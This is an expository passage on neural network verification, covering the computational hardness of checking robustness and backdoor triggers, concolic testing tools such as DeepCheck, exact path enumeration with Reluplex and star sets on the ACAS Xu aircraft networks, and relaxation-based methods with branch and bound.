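Checking for backdoors is harder because it requires a search as well as a proof. An attacker who tampers with the training data can make a network assign a chosen class to every image that contains a small patch of pixels, called a trigger. Confirming that a given patch is a trigger means proving that all images with the patch receive that class, which is already a co-NP problem. Finding a trigger also requires searching through the possible patches, and there are 2ᵏ of them if the patch has k pixels that are each black or white. Problems that ask whether some x exists such that a condition holds for every y form the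 class Σ₂ᴾ. Wurm shows that, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a ladder of classes built on NP) collapses, no method can decide whether a trigger exists with only polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier. The proof assumes that patch values come from a finite list, as pixel values do. For arbitrary real values, hardness is an open question.

Checking the effect of faults in the weights is hard for a different reason. In ordinary verification the weights are known constants, so each path condition is linear in the input. If the weights are also unknown, even two neurons in a row without a ReLU compute w₂w₁x, a product of unknowns. The problem is then to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that are no harder than this one. Wurm proves that the fault problem is among the hardest in ∃ℝ even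 for networks with no ReLUs, which ordinary verification handles with a linear program. The result still holds when the permitted error in each weight shrinks as the network grows, but it requires some weights to be used in two places, as they are in a convolutional network.

### Counting the pieces

The complexity class #P contains problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the linear regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions from the third section, so no polynomial-time algorithm can count them unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

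A network can be a sum of terms ReLU(wᵢ · x), one for each hyperplane in a given collection through the origin. Each part of the space between the hyperplanes then has its own affine formula, so counting the network's regions means counting these parts, which was already known to be #P-hard. In three dimensions, for example, the planes x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and x₁ = x₃ make six parts, one for each way to order the three coordinates when they are all different. Three planes through the origin can make eight parts, but these make fewer because they all contain the line x₁ = x₂ = x₃.

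With two hidden layers, deciding whether the function has more than one linear region is NP-complete. The reduction uses a network like the one at the end of the previous section, whose output is zero everywhere unless a formula has a solution. (For activation regions the question is trivial, since any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight creates a second region.) With three hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues build a network for a formula with n variables that has one open connected region if the formula has no solution and more than 2ⁿ if it has one. Even a very rough estimate of the number of regions would show whether the formula has a solution, so computing such an estimate is NP-hard.

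For one hidden layer, however, counting is hard only when the hyperplanes have a special arrangement, such as three planes that share a line. Almost any small change to the weights and biases puts the hyperplanes in general position, and the sum of binomial coefficients from the third section then gives the exact count directly.

### Do the hard cases survive noise?

Verification might be hard only for networks whose weights happen to fit together exactly, like the 1/3 and 2/3 used in the clause encoding. Nobody trains a classifier to encode a logical formula, but researchers do build such networks on purpose. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), for example, turned Boolean formulas into 96 test cases for verification tools.

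Smoothed analysis tests whether hard cases depend on exact values. An adversary chooses the worst instance, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and we measure the average running time over the noise. In 2004 Spielman and Teng used it to explain why the simplex method for linear programming, which is slow on some artificial problems, is fast in practice.

Soltanalian applied it to verification by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. By the theorem, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network perturbed this way, unless NP is contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using random choices, with a small chance of error. Most computer scientists believe BPP does not contain NP.

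The plain reduction would fail with noise in the weights. The maximum for a formula with a solution differs by only 1/3 from the maximum for a formula that always leaves one clause unsatisfied, however long the formulas are. Longer formulas need more weights, so the combined errors in the weights eventually exceed that difference.

Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem by Håstad. It is NP-hard to tell whether a formula has a solution or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of its clauses unsatisfied, even if we know that one of the two is true. With 6,000 clauses, the network's maximum is 2,000 if there is a solution and at most 1,800 if there is none. A threshold of 1,900 leaves a margin of 100 on either side, while the noise shifts the output by at most about 54 on average. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, so the margin stays larger, and the probability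 that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). If a verifier were fast on such noisy networks, we could quickly tell the two kinds of formula apart by encoding the formula, adding noise ourselves and running the verifier.

An experiment with copies of the eight-clause network illustrates why the margin has to grow. Soltanalian measured the level of noise in the copies at which a guarantee of an unchanged verdict failed half the time. When every copy was unsatisfiable, this level fell only from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.00113 for 128. When all but one copy had solutions, it fell to 0.0000085.

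The objection about coincidences is right for counting the regions of one hidden layer but wrong for verification. A weaker objection remains: the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, so the result does not show how long verification takes on networks trained on real data. The noise is also small compared with the weights, and it leaves the input range and the threshold unchanged. Soltanalian notes that fast algorithms may still exist for networks with few inputs, networks in which few neurons can switch within the range under test, and trained networks with wide safety margins. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which natural assumptions would make a network's regions few and easy to list, and whether trained networks satisfy them.

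## Following paths one by one: testing and exact enumeration

Worst-case theorems do not establish how long it takes to analyse a given trained network. One way to find out is to time an analysis that follows either a few chosen paths through the network or all of them.

### One input and its path

Concolic execution follows the path of an actual input, so it starts from a path known to be feasible. It stores each value in the program as a number and a formula for that number in terms of the inputs. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) describes a tool for Python programs that updates both at each operation. The number determines which branch the program takes, and the formula gives the constraint to record.

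Suppose the seven-neuron network from the second section answers "yes" when its output is positive and "no" otherwise. We run it at a = 10 and b = 2, where the output is 6, and treat only a as symbolic. The four sums of the first layer are then

a + 4, a − 4, −a − 4 and −a + 4.

At a = 10 the first two are positive and the last two are negative, and together the four constraints amount to a > 4. The second layer's constraints already hold whenever a > 4, and the output is a − 4. This is positive for every a > 4, so with b = 2 no input on this path gets the answer "no".

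To leave the path, we keep the first constraint, a + 4 ≥ 0, and negate the second, which gives a − 4 < 0. A solver might return a = 3. The next run, at (3, 2), gives −3, and the answer is "no".

A full concolic search repeats this step with one constraint after another. Each run of a network records up to one constraint per neuron, so the tool must choose which to negate first. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), tools for neural networks mostly aim to improve coverage, a measure of how much of the network the tests have exercised. The Python tool instead ranks branches by their influence on the network's decision.

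### Changing one or two pixels

DeepCheck, the 2018 tool by Gopinath and colleagues, stays on the path of a chosen image instead of negating constraints. It looks for another image on that path that the network classifies differently. Gopinath and colleagues tried it on a digit classifier like the one in the first section, with 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons. They had trained the classifier on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, and it was 92% accurate.

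On a single path, each of the ten scores is an affine function of the pixels. Each route from a pixel to a score that passes only through neurons that are on contributes the product of its weights, and the pixel's coefficient is the sum of these products. DeepCheck computes the coefficients during the run. It stores 784 of them with every neuron and sets them to zero if the neuron is off.

The tool can then rank the pixels by their coefficients in the winning score, by the coefficients' absolute values, or by each coefficient times its pixel's value. None of these rankings needs a solver. The third traced the shape of the digit most closely.

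To look for a one-pixel attack, DeepCheck makes one pixel symbolic and leaves the other 783 at their values in the image. If X is the symbolic pixel, each neuron's constraint has the form

B + C·X > 0 or B + C·X ≤ 0,

with known numbers B and C. Each constraint is therefore a lower or upper limit on X (or no limit at all, if C is zero), and the whole path condition is an interval. Making some other digit win adds nine more inequalities of the same kind. The SMT solver Z3 then looks for a suitable value of X.

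All ten test images, one per digit, had at least one pixel that could change the answer in this way. There were 126 such pixels, ranging from one each in the images of 2, 3 and 6 to 47 in the image of 7. In the image of 3, setting one pixel to black made the network answer 8. A search from the top left corner reached that pixel on the 346th attempt, while a search in the order of the third ranking reached it on the 21st. No image needed more than 21 attempts with that ranking, and in four images the top-ranked pixel changed the answer.

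An image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, too many for DeepCheck to try. Gopinath and colleagues tried only the 741 pairs among the 39 highest-ranked pixels. Between 48 and 651 of these pairs changed the network's answer, depending on the image. Across all ten images, there were 819 successful pairs in which neither pixel changed the answer alone.

*Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network receives each word as 30 numbers, so DeepCheck makes all 30 symbolic for each of the highest-ranked words. The solver's solution rarely matches an actual word, so the tool substitutes the nearest one and runs the network again. Replacing "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode" changed the network's classification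 of one review from negative to positive. For seven of eleven reviews, choosing words by rank produced an attack that changed fewer words than choosing them at random. Some attacks failed after the substitution, possibly because the nearest word moved the input to another path.

If the search finds no solution, this proves robustness only to changes in the chosen pixels that leave every neuron on or off as before, because the constraints include the path condition. Gopinath and colleagues describe it as a proof that the network is robust to changes in those pixels, which is too strong. In the seven-neuron example, no value of a on the path of (10, 2) changes the answer, but a = 3, on another path, does. The attacks that DeepCheck finds are real, though, and Gopinath and colleagues were surprised to find so many on the original path. Earlier testing tools did not search that path because they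 tried to activate new combinations of neurons.

### A general tool for the same job

*NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translates a trained network into Java and passes it to Symbolic PathFinder, an existing tool for ordinary programs that can follow a single input or fork at every branch. The group included some of DeepCheck's developers. Given an image of an 8 with one symbolic pixel, NeuroSPF took 54 seconds to find that raising the pixel from 0 to 218 makes the network classify the image as a 9. Users can also make weights symbolic, for example to search for a repair.

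Much of the early slowness came from loading the network rather than from following paths. Classifying 100 images with one of the test networks took 0.2 seconds in plain Java but 40 minutes inside Symbolic PathFinder, mostly because the tool read the weights from files through its slow interpreter. When NeuroSPF loaded the weights outside the interpreter, the run took 43 seconds. Usman and colleagues still write that making all inputs symbolic "will likely not scale".

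### Listing every feasible path

A proof for all inputs must cover every feasible path. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022) first list the feasible paths of a network and then check the property on each path separately. (DSE stands for dynamic symbolic execution, another name for the concolic method.)

Their smaller network had 19 ReLUs, so there were 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations of on and off. When they built every combination before checking feasibility, the run had not finished after five days. Checking after each layer and dropping every partial path that no input could take cut the time to five hours, or 50 minutes with the checks running in parallel on a server with 72 processors. Only about 1% of the combinations in their tests were feasible, or roughly 5,000 paths for this network.

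For a network with 38 ReLUs, they compared the two-step method with giving the whole problem to an SMT solver:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| List the feasible paths, in parallel | 15 hours |
| Check one property on the listed paths | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| Check the property on the whole network with MathSAT | 43 minutes |
| Check the property on the whole network with Z3 | 5.9 days |

The share of feasible paths in this network must have been far below 1%. One percent of 2³⁸ is 2.7 billion, and no server could solve that many problems in under six minutes.

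For a single property, MathSAT is clearly the better choice. But the list of paths does not depend on the property, so each further check takes only 5 minutes 25 seconds. If every property took equally long, the two-step method would become faster overall than MathSAT at about the 24th property. It would probably need more properties to catch up in total processor time, since listing the paths kept a large server busy for 15 hours. These results cover only two networks, and Böing and colleagues call them preliminary.

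### The aircraft networks

Researchers have tested exact methods mostly on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid mid-air collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks totalling less than 3 MB. The networks only approximate the table, so someone has to check that their advice is still safe.

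Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

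A network of this size can have about 20 billion regions over the whole input space, according to the estimate by Hanin and Rolnick in the fourth section. Most properties concern a small part of that space, so listing all the paths for one property is conceivable.

*Reluplex* set out ten properties. Property 3, for instance, says that a network must never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

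### Splitting only when necessary

An ordinary SMT solver can treat each ReLU as a choice between on and off, but it may then have to work through the combinations one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues designed the Reluplex algorithm to postpone these choices. It extends the simplex method, which starts from a trial solution and repairs violated constraints one at a time.

Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, s for its weighted sum and r for its output, and lets them violate r = max(0, s) for a while. The worked example in *Reluplex* has one input x and two neurons, with

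s₁ = x, s₂ = −x and y = r₁ + r₂.

The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output y between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

- The output y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep y = r₁ + r₂ true, it also raises r₁ to 0.5.
- Now r₁ is 0.5 but s₁ is 0, which violates the ReLU. Reluplex raises s₁ to 0.5.
- Because s₁ = x and s₂ = −x, it sets x to 0.5 and s₂ to −0.5.
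- The second ReLU still holds, since r₂ = 0 = max(0, −0.5).

Every constraint is now true and the answer is x = 0.5. Reluplex never had to consider separate cases for on and off.

If the same ReLU keeps breaking, the algorithm does split, which in the experiments happened after five repairs of one neuron. It also calculates upper and lower limits for each variable as it goes. If these limits show that a neuron's sum cannot be negative in the current case, the neuron is on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the neurons, the limits determined whether each of the others was on or off. When a case is contradictory, Reluplex traces the contradiction to the split that caused it, and may undo several later splits at once.

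They compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Z3 and CVC4 answered none, and Yices and MathSAT answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs, answered three within about a second each and ran out of time on the rest, apparently whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds each, although it used a modified version of the free program GLPK as its linear solver.

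The ten real properties were harder. Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took about four and a half days and 1.5 million splits in total. For every property, the deepest chain of nested splits involved at most 69 of the 300 neurons on average. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which a network contradicted the original table, a fault that had also appeared in simulations. But Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its results are therefore not fully guaranteed.

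Others have built on the algorithm. Marabou is its faster successor, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the approach to convolutional networks.

### Carrying sets through the layers

Geometric path enumeration does not postpone the splits. It pushes a whole set of inputs through the network, one neuron at a time, and cuts the set in two wherever a neuron can be both on and off. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, represent each piece as a star set,

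{c + Gα : α in P},

where P is a set of inputs with flat sides, G is a matrix and c is a vector. This is the same information that symbolic execution stores for each path in the second section. P contains the inputs that satisfy the path condition, and G and c give the affine function computed so far.

Weighted sums and splits change P, G and c by the same rules as in symbolic execution. A linear program computes the smallest and largest values of a neuron's sum over P to check whether the set must be split. If both values have the same sign, no split is needed.

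In the aircraft networks, P always has five dimensions, although the layers have 50 neurons each. An older method describes each layer's set of values directly by its flat sides. After every weighted sum, it must convert the sides into corners and back, which is slow in 50 dimensions. *NNV* (2020), which describes an earlier tool that uses star sets, also reports that star sets are much faster.

It is less clear whether star sets alone beat Reluplex. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) cites an experiment on the aircraft networks in which star sets were almost 19 times faster on average. But *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports that NNV's star sets finished only 14 of the 45 networks for each of properties 1 and 2, while Reluplex finished 28 for property 1 and 43 for property 2. The star sets finished every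 network for properties 3 and 4, which cover only aircraft directly ahead and so presumably leave fewer paths.

Bak and colleagues kept the enumeration and made each step cheaper:

- They follow one path to the end before starting the next. Within ten minutes per problem, this solved about 120 of 180 problems, against 90 when all paths advanced together. The gain came mainly where a property fails, because the search can stop at the first violation.
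- They carry one actual input along with each set, as a concolic tool does. If the neuron is on for that input, the solver only has to check whether it can also be off.
- They keep a slightly larger set of a simpler shape (a relaxation), whose limits take only a short sum to compute. If the neuron cannot switch even on the larger set, they skip the solver.
- They compute the limits of all neurons in a layer before the first split. A neuron that cannot switch in the whole set cannot switch in any part of it.

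For property 1 on the first network, the changes after the first one cut the time from 399 seconds to 50 on a single thread, and using twelve threads cut it to 10. The program visited the same paths in each case. The final version solved each of the 180 problems (four properties on 45 networks) in under ten minutes on a laptop. One of them, which no tool in an earlier comparison had solved, had 484,555 paths.

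The tool in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) can also stop early. It lists complete regions of the input space one at a time, rather than working through the network layer by layer, and returns the first unsafe region it finds.

### The number of cases and the cost of each

Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. The table lists the running times in seconds. The Reluplex times are from 2017, and the others are from the 2020 comparison that Bak and colleagues ran on one laptop.

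| Property | Verdict | Reluplex | Marabou | NNV | Bak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | holds | 19,355 | 1,969 | 671 | 13 |
| 6 | holds | 180,288 | 30,180 | 13,842 | 143 |
| 7 | fails | no result | no result | no result | 5,948 |
| 8 | fails | 40,102 | no result | no result | 0.7 |
| 9 | holds | 99,634 | 15,235 | 12,576 | 88 |
| 10 | holds | 19,944 | 2,795 | 457 | 12 |

On property 9, Reluplex made 227,002 splits. Each split adds one case, so it had to settle about 227,000 cases, while Bak and colleagues visited 338,600 paths. Postponing the splits therefore reduced the number of cases by only about a third. But Reluplex took about 0.44 seconds per case, compared with about 3 milliseconds of processor time per path for Bak and colleagues. Faster hardware can explain only part of this difference, because NNV visited the same 338,600 paths and took over 140 times as long as the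 improved program on the same laptop.

So the third premise of the argument, that the work of analysis grows with the number of behaviours, holds for these methods, but the number of behaviours alone does not predict the running time. Most of the reduction in running time came from ruling out cases early or making fewer solver calls. Böing and colleagues went from more than five days to five hours just by checking after each layer, with Z3 as the solver in both cases. Gurobi, though a fast solver, timed out without such pruning. The choice of solver still matters, since MathSAT was about 200 times as fast as Z3 on the network with 38 ReLUs.

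Property 7 applies to the entire input space. Bak and colleagues' program went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation. That is compatible with the estimate of 20 billion regions, but because the search stopped early, it gives only a lower limit on the number of paths.

### One list for many questions

A stored list of paths is most useful for answering many questions about the same network. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, tested this on three networks that control a pendulum, a quadcopter and a satellite. They checked whether each system could reach an unsafe state within a given number of control steps. They computed the controller's linear pieces once and reused them at every step, whereas Reluplex had to start afresh each time.

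| Controller | Steps checked in one hour, stored pieces | Steps checked in one hour, Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum run stopped at step 51, after about half an hour, because it had found a way for the pendulum to fall below the horizontal.

### Narrow inputs

These controllers have only two inputs, which keeps the number of pieces manageable. Sotoudeh and Thakur similarly reduced an aircraft network's five inputs to two by fixing the other aircraft's heading and both aircraft's speeds, so that only the other aircraft's position varied. For each of eight such settings, their program listed between 30,769 and 38,965 linear pieces in 10 to 13 seconds, which allowed them to draw an exact map of the network's advice. One map showed that the network advises a weak left turn, towards the other aircraft, when that aircraft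 is in a certain band behind and to the left.

But each map holds for only one heading and one pair of speeds. The advice may differ at any other speed, and no finite number of maps covers all speeds. DeepCheck's search is limited in the same way but more severely, because it fixes 782 or 783 of the 784 pixels.

Letting all inputs vary within a small range avoids such gaps, but the proof time rises steeply with the range. For one aircraft network and one starting point, Katz and colleagues checked whether the advice stays the same when every input may change by up to a given amount. The proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05, and four hours for 0.1.

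Image networks have hundreds of inputs or more, so even a small input range may contain too many paths to follow. Bak and colleagues ran their program on image networks with thousands of neurons, and it succeeded when the permitted change to the input was small enough. They still consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks.

Exact enumeration can be wasteful on small networks too. Property 1 requires that the score for "clear of conflict" never exceed 1,500 on the original scale. On the first network, the score never reaches 1, but Bak and colleagues' program still had to visit every path, which took 10 seconds. Neurify, a tool that works with rough limits on the output, proved the property in a tenth of a second.

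## Proving properties without listing the paths

Neurify beat path enumeration on the aircraft network because it computed limits on the output that hold for all permitted inputs at once, without having to visit every path. This can work even when there are far too many paths to list. Tools like this are the main evidence against the argument's third premise, that the work of analysis grows with the number of behaviours.

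Some methods avoid listing the paths by using relaxation, which replaces the set of values that a network can produce with a larger set that has a simpler shape. If nothing in the larger set violates the property, the network cannot violate it. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. But if something in the larger set violates the property, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that value. A method is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Albarghouthi divides the field into complete methods based on constraints, such as Reluplex, and approximate methods based on relaxation.

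### Intervals

The simplest relaxation keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. The lower limit does the reverse. A ReLU then turns negative limits into zero. The calculation is a single pass through the network and takes about as much computation as running it on two inputs.

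This is enough to bound the sum max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x₃₀₀) from the first section. If every input lies between −1 and 1, every term lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 300. Both bounds are exact, although the network has 2³⁰⁰ feasible paths.

Intervals do less well on the seven-neuron network from the second section. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output is at least −5.

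- Each of the four sums in the first layer, such as a + 2b, lies between −3 and 3. So h1, h2, h3 and h4 each lie between 0 and 3.
- Their total lies between 0 and 12. Subtracting 2 gives the sum for k1, so k1 is at most 10.
- The sums for k2 and k3 are h1 − 6 and h4 − 6. Both are at most −3, so these neurons are off.
- The output is therefore −k1, which lies between −10 and 0.

The property is true, but a lower limit of −10 does not prove it. The total of 12 would require all four neurons to equal 3 at once, but h1 and h3 are never both positive because their sums are a + 2b and −a − 2b. Separate limits for each neuron do not capture this dependence. The true total is the larger of 2|a| and 4|b|, so it never exceeds 4, and the output never falls below −2.

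### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope keeps part of the dependence. It expresses every value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Here a and b can serve as the first two unknowns. Weighted sums stay exact, since we only have to add up the multiples. For a ReLU whose sum z lies between −3 and 3, the method substitutes a sloping band that contains the whole graph of the function:

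h = z/2 + 3/4 + (3/4)e,

where e is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The first and third neurons become

h1 = (a + 2b)/2 + 3/4 + (3/4)e₁

h3 = (−a − 2b)/2 + 3/4 + (3/4)e₃.

When we add them, a and b cancel. The same happens with h2 and h4, and the total is

3 + (3/4)(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄),

which lies between 0 and 6. So k1 is at most 4 and the output is at least −4, which proves the property.

Zonotopes can give looser limits than intervals. The band for k1 extends down to −4/3, so the zonotope allows outputs up to 4/3, while intervals give the correct upper limit of 0. A tool can compute both and keep the tighter limit on each side.

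Linear bounds drop the requirement that the band have parallel sides. They use one line above the ReLU and another below it. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the best choice depends on the property. The tool α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to make the final limit as tight as possible. In our network l = −3 and u = 3, so each h is at most (z + 3)/2. When we substitute the four sums for z and add the results, a and b cancel again, so the total is at most 6.

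This substitution resembles symbolic execution, but it never forks. Linear bounds keep a single copy, with inequalities where the exact formulas would be.

### Neurons that cannot switch

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, call a neuron stable if it stays on or stays off throughout the input set, and unstable if it switches. A stable neuron needs no relaxation, because it always computes its sum or always computes zero. In the example, k2 and k3 are stable, so at most 2⁵ = 32 of the 128 on/off combinations remain. If every neuron is stable, the network is affine on the input set, so its limits are easy to compute exactly.

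The number of unstable neurons depends on how someone wrote the network as well as on what it computes. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and passes z on unchanged. But we can also write

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which has two unstable neurons and gives the same result. The tool ReluSplitter makes stable neurons unstable on purpose, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It produces networks that compute the same function as the originals but are harder to verify, and its developers use them to test verification tools.

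### Branch and bound

When the limits are too loose, a tool can divide the problem into cases. Branch and bound works as follows:

1. Compute limits on the output for the current case.
2. If they prove the property, close the case. If an actual input violates the property, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the case in two, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
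4. Repeat until no case is open.

Repeated splitting eventually makes every neuron stable, and the limits are then exact, so the method is complete. In the worst case it visits every path, but it can stop much earlier.

Intervals alone can prove the property of the seven-neuron network if we split on the signs of a + 2b and a − 2b. If both are nonnegative, h3 and h4 are off, and h1 and h2 are each at most 3, so the total is at most 6 and the output is at least −4. The other three cases give the same limits because two of the four neurons are off in each.

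| Method | Cases | Limit on h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 | Lower limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 12 | −10 |
| Zonotopes or linear bounds | 1 | 6 | −4 |
| Intervals with both signs known | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Linear bounds with both signs known | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| True values | | 4 | −2 |

Six of the network's thirteen regions have area inside this square, so checking four cases is only a small saving over full symbolic execution. The saving comes from not splitting on k1, even though it can still switch in two of the cases, the top and bottom wedges of the plane. In a network with a hundred neurons like k1, each one left unsplit could cut the number of cases by up to half.

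When both signs are known, linear bounds give the exact limit because the first layer is affine. The total is 2a, 4b, −4b or −2a, depending on the case.

### Where to split

Some tools divide the range of an input instead of fixing the state of a neuron. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show how this can fail, with a network that computes the larger of x and y as

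ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x),

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The true upper limit is 1. Intervals give 2 and linear bounds give 3/2. If we halve the range of x ten times, always keeping the upper half, x lies between 1 − 1/1024 and 1. The second neuron is still unstable, and the upper limit is about 1.001. However often we halve the range, the limit stays above 1.

A single split on the sign of y − x proves that the output never exceeds 1. If y − x is negative, the output is x. Otherwise it is x + (y − x) = y, and both x and y are at most 1. Dividing the input range also works for a looser bound, but less efficiently. For example, cutting the range of x into 128 equal slices is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.01.

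Hjort and Rezine combine the two approaches. They use the linear formula for an unstable neuron's sum to decide where to cut the input space, then rotate the coordinates so that the cut becomes a limit on a single coordinate. On the aircraft networks, this took up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, an older tool that halves one input range at a time.

The order of the splits can matter even more. Mao and colleagues extend the network for the maximum to d inputs by taking the maximum of the first two, then of that result and the third, and so on. The extended network has d − 1 unstable neurons and 2^(d − 1) activation patterns. They show that branch and bound visits every pattern if it relaxes each neuron separately. With 20 inputs, there are 524,288 patterns.

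This count depends on their rules that a case closes only when every neuron in it is stable and that neurons are split in the worst possible order. To prove only that the output never exceeds 1, we can start with the last neuron. If it is off, the output is the last input, which is at most 1. If it is on, the last input cancels and the output is the maximum of the other 19 inputs. Repeating this takes 20 cases in all. The number of paths is the same in both searches, but the first takes 26,000 times as many cases.

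### What a relaxation cannot express

Using a better relaxation for each neuron does not always remove the need for splitting. For a single ReLU, the tightest convex relaxation is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and z and above by the line from the previous formulas. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) But according to Mao and colleagues, Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that treating each neuron separately cannot give exact bounds for ReLU networks in general. This limitation became known as the single-neuron convex barrier.

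In 2024 Baader and colleagues proved the stronger result that no ReLU network for the maximum of two inputs has exact limits under the triangle relaxation. Only functions of a single variable have a network with exact limits.

Relaxations that cover several neurons together can do better. For the maximum written as y + ReLU(x − y), the missing fact is

ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y,

which holds because x and y are at most 1. Adding y to both sides gives the exact limit of 1. The triangle cannot contain this inequality, since it involves only x − y and not y itself. With one such inequality per layer, Mao and colleagues get exact limits for the maximum of any number of inputs without splitting.

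They also prove that multi-neuron relaxations have a barrier of their own. One of their examples has inputs x and y between −1 and 1 and computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x − 1.5y − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x + 1.5y − 0.5)

output = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

The input (−1, −1) gives u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0, and (−1, 1) gives u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2. If both are positive, their sum is −2x − 1, which is at most 1. So the pair (1, 1) never occurs, and the smallest output is 1. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Even the best convex relaxation of the first layer therefore gives a lower limit of 0 or less. Multiplying the output weights by a constant can make the gap between this limit and the true minimum as large as we like.

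Mao and colleagues show that relaxing several layers together does not help in general. One can separate the two halves of the network with layers that copy their input, adding enough that no group of layers spans both halves. Even if a group can include a fixed share of the layers, however close to 100%, the error can be arbitrarily large for some networks.

If P ≠ NP, we expect every fast relaxation to be inexact on some networks, because exact limits would solve 3-SAT. This theorem holds whether or not P = NP, and it also covers relaxations with unlimited computing time. However, every function that a ReLU network can compute can be computed by some network for which a layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact limits. The proof adds a final layer that clips the output to its true range. Building that layer requires already knowing the range, which is what the verification was supposed to find.

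In the example with u₁ and u₂, splitting on the signs of the two sums gives the exact answer. Mao and colleagues conclude that a convex relaxation can only be one part of a complete method, such as the bounding step in branch and bound.

### Training networks to be easy to verify

The looseness of the limits also depends on the weights, so a network can be trained to be easier to verify. Ordinary training computes the error on each image from the scores for that image alone. Training with interval bounds also computes limits on the scores over a small neighbourhood of the image and adds the worst case within these limits to the error. Reducing this error tightens the limits, so the finished network needs fewer splits.

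Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition. He then tried to prove, for 10,000 test images per network, that no small change to the image alters a correct answer. Ladner and colleagues report the results with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, a change of 2/255 means each colour value may move by up to two brightness steps out of 255.

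| Images | Permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
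| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The networks trained for changes of 8/255 left far fewer images undecided than those trained for 2/255, even though a wider neighbourhood contains more paths and is harder to check when the weights are fixed. Training them this way also made them much less accurate. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right, so even the most accurate network in the table lost some accuracy in being made verifiable.

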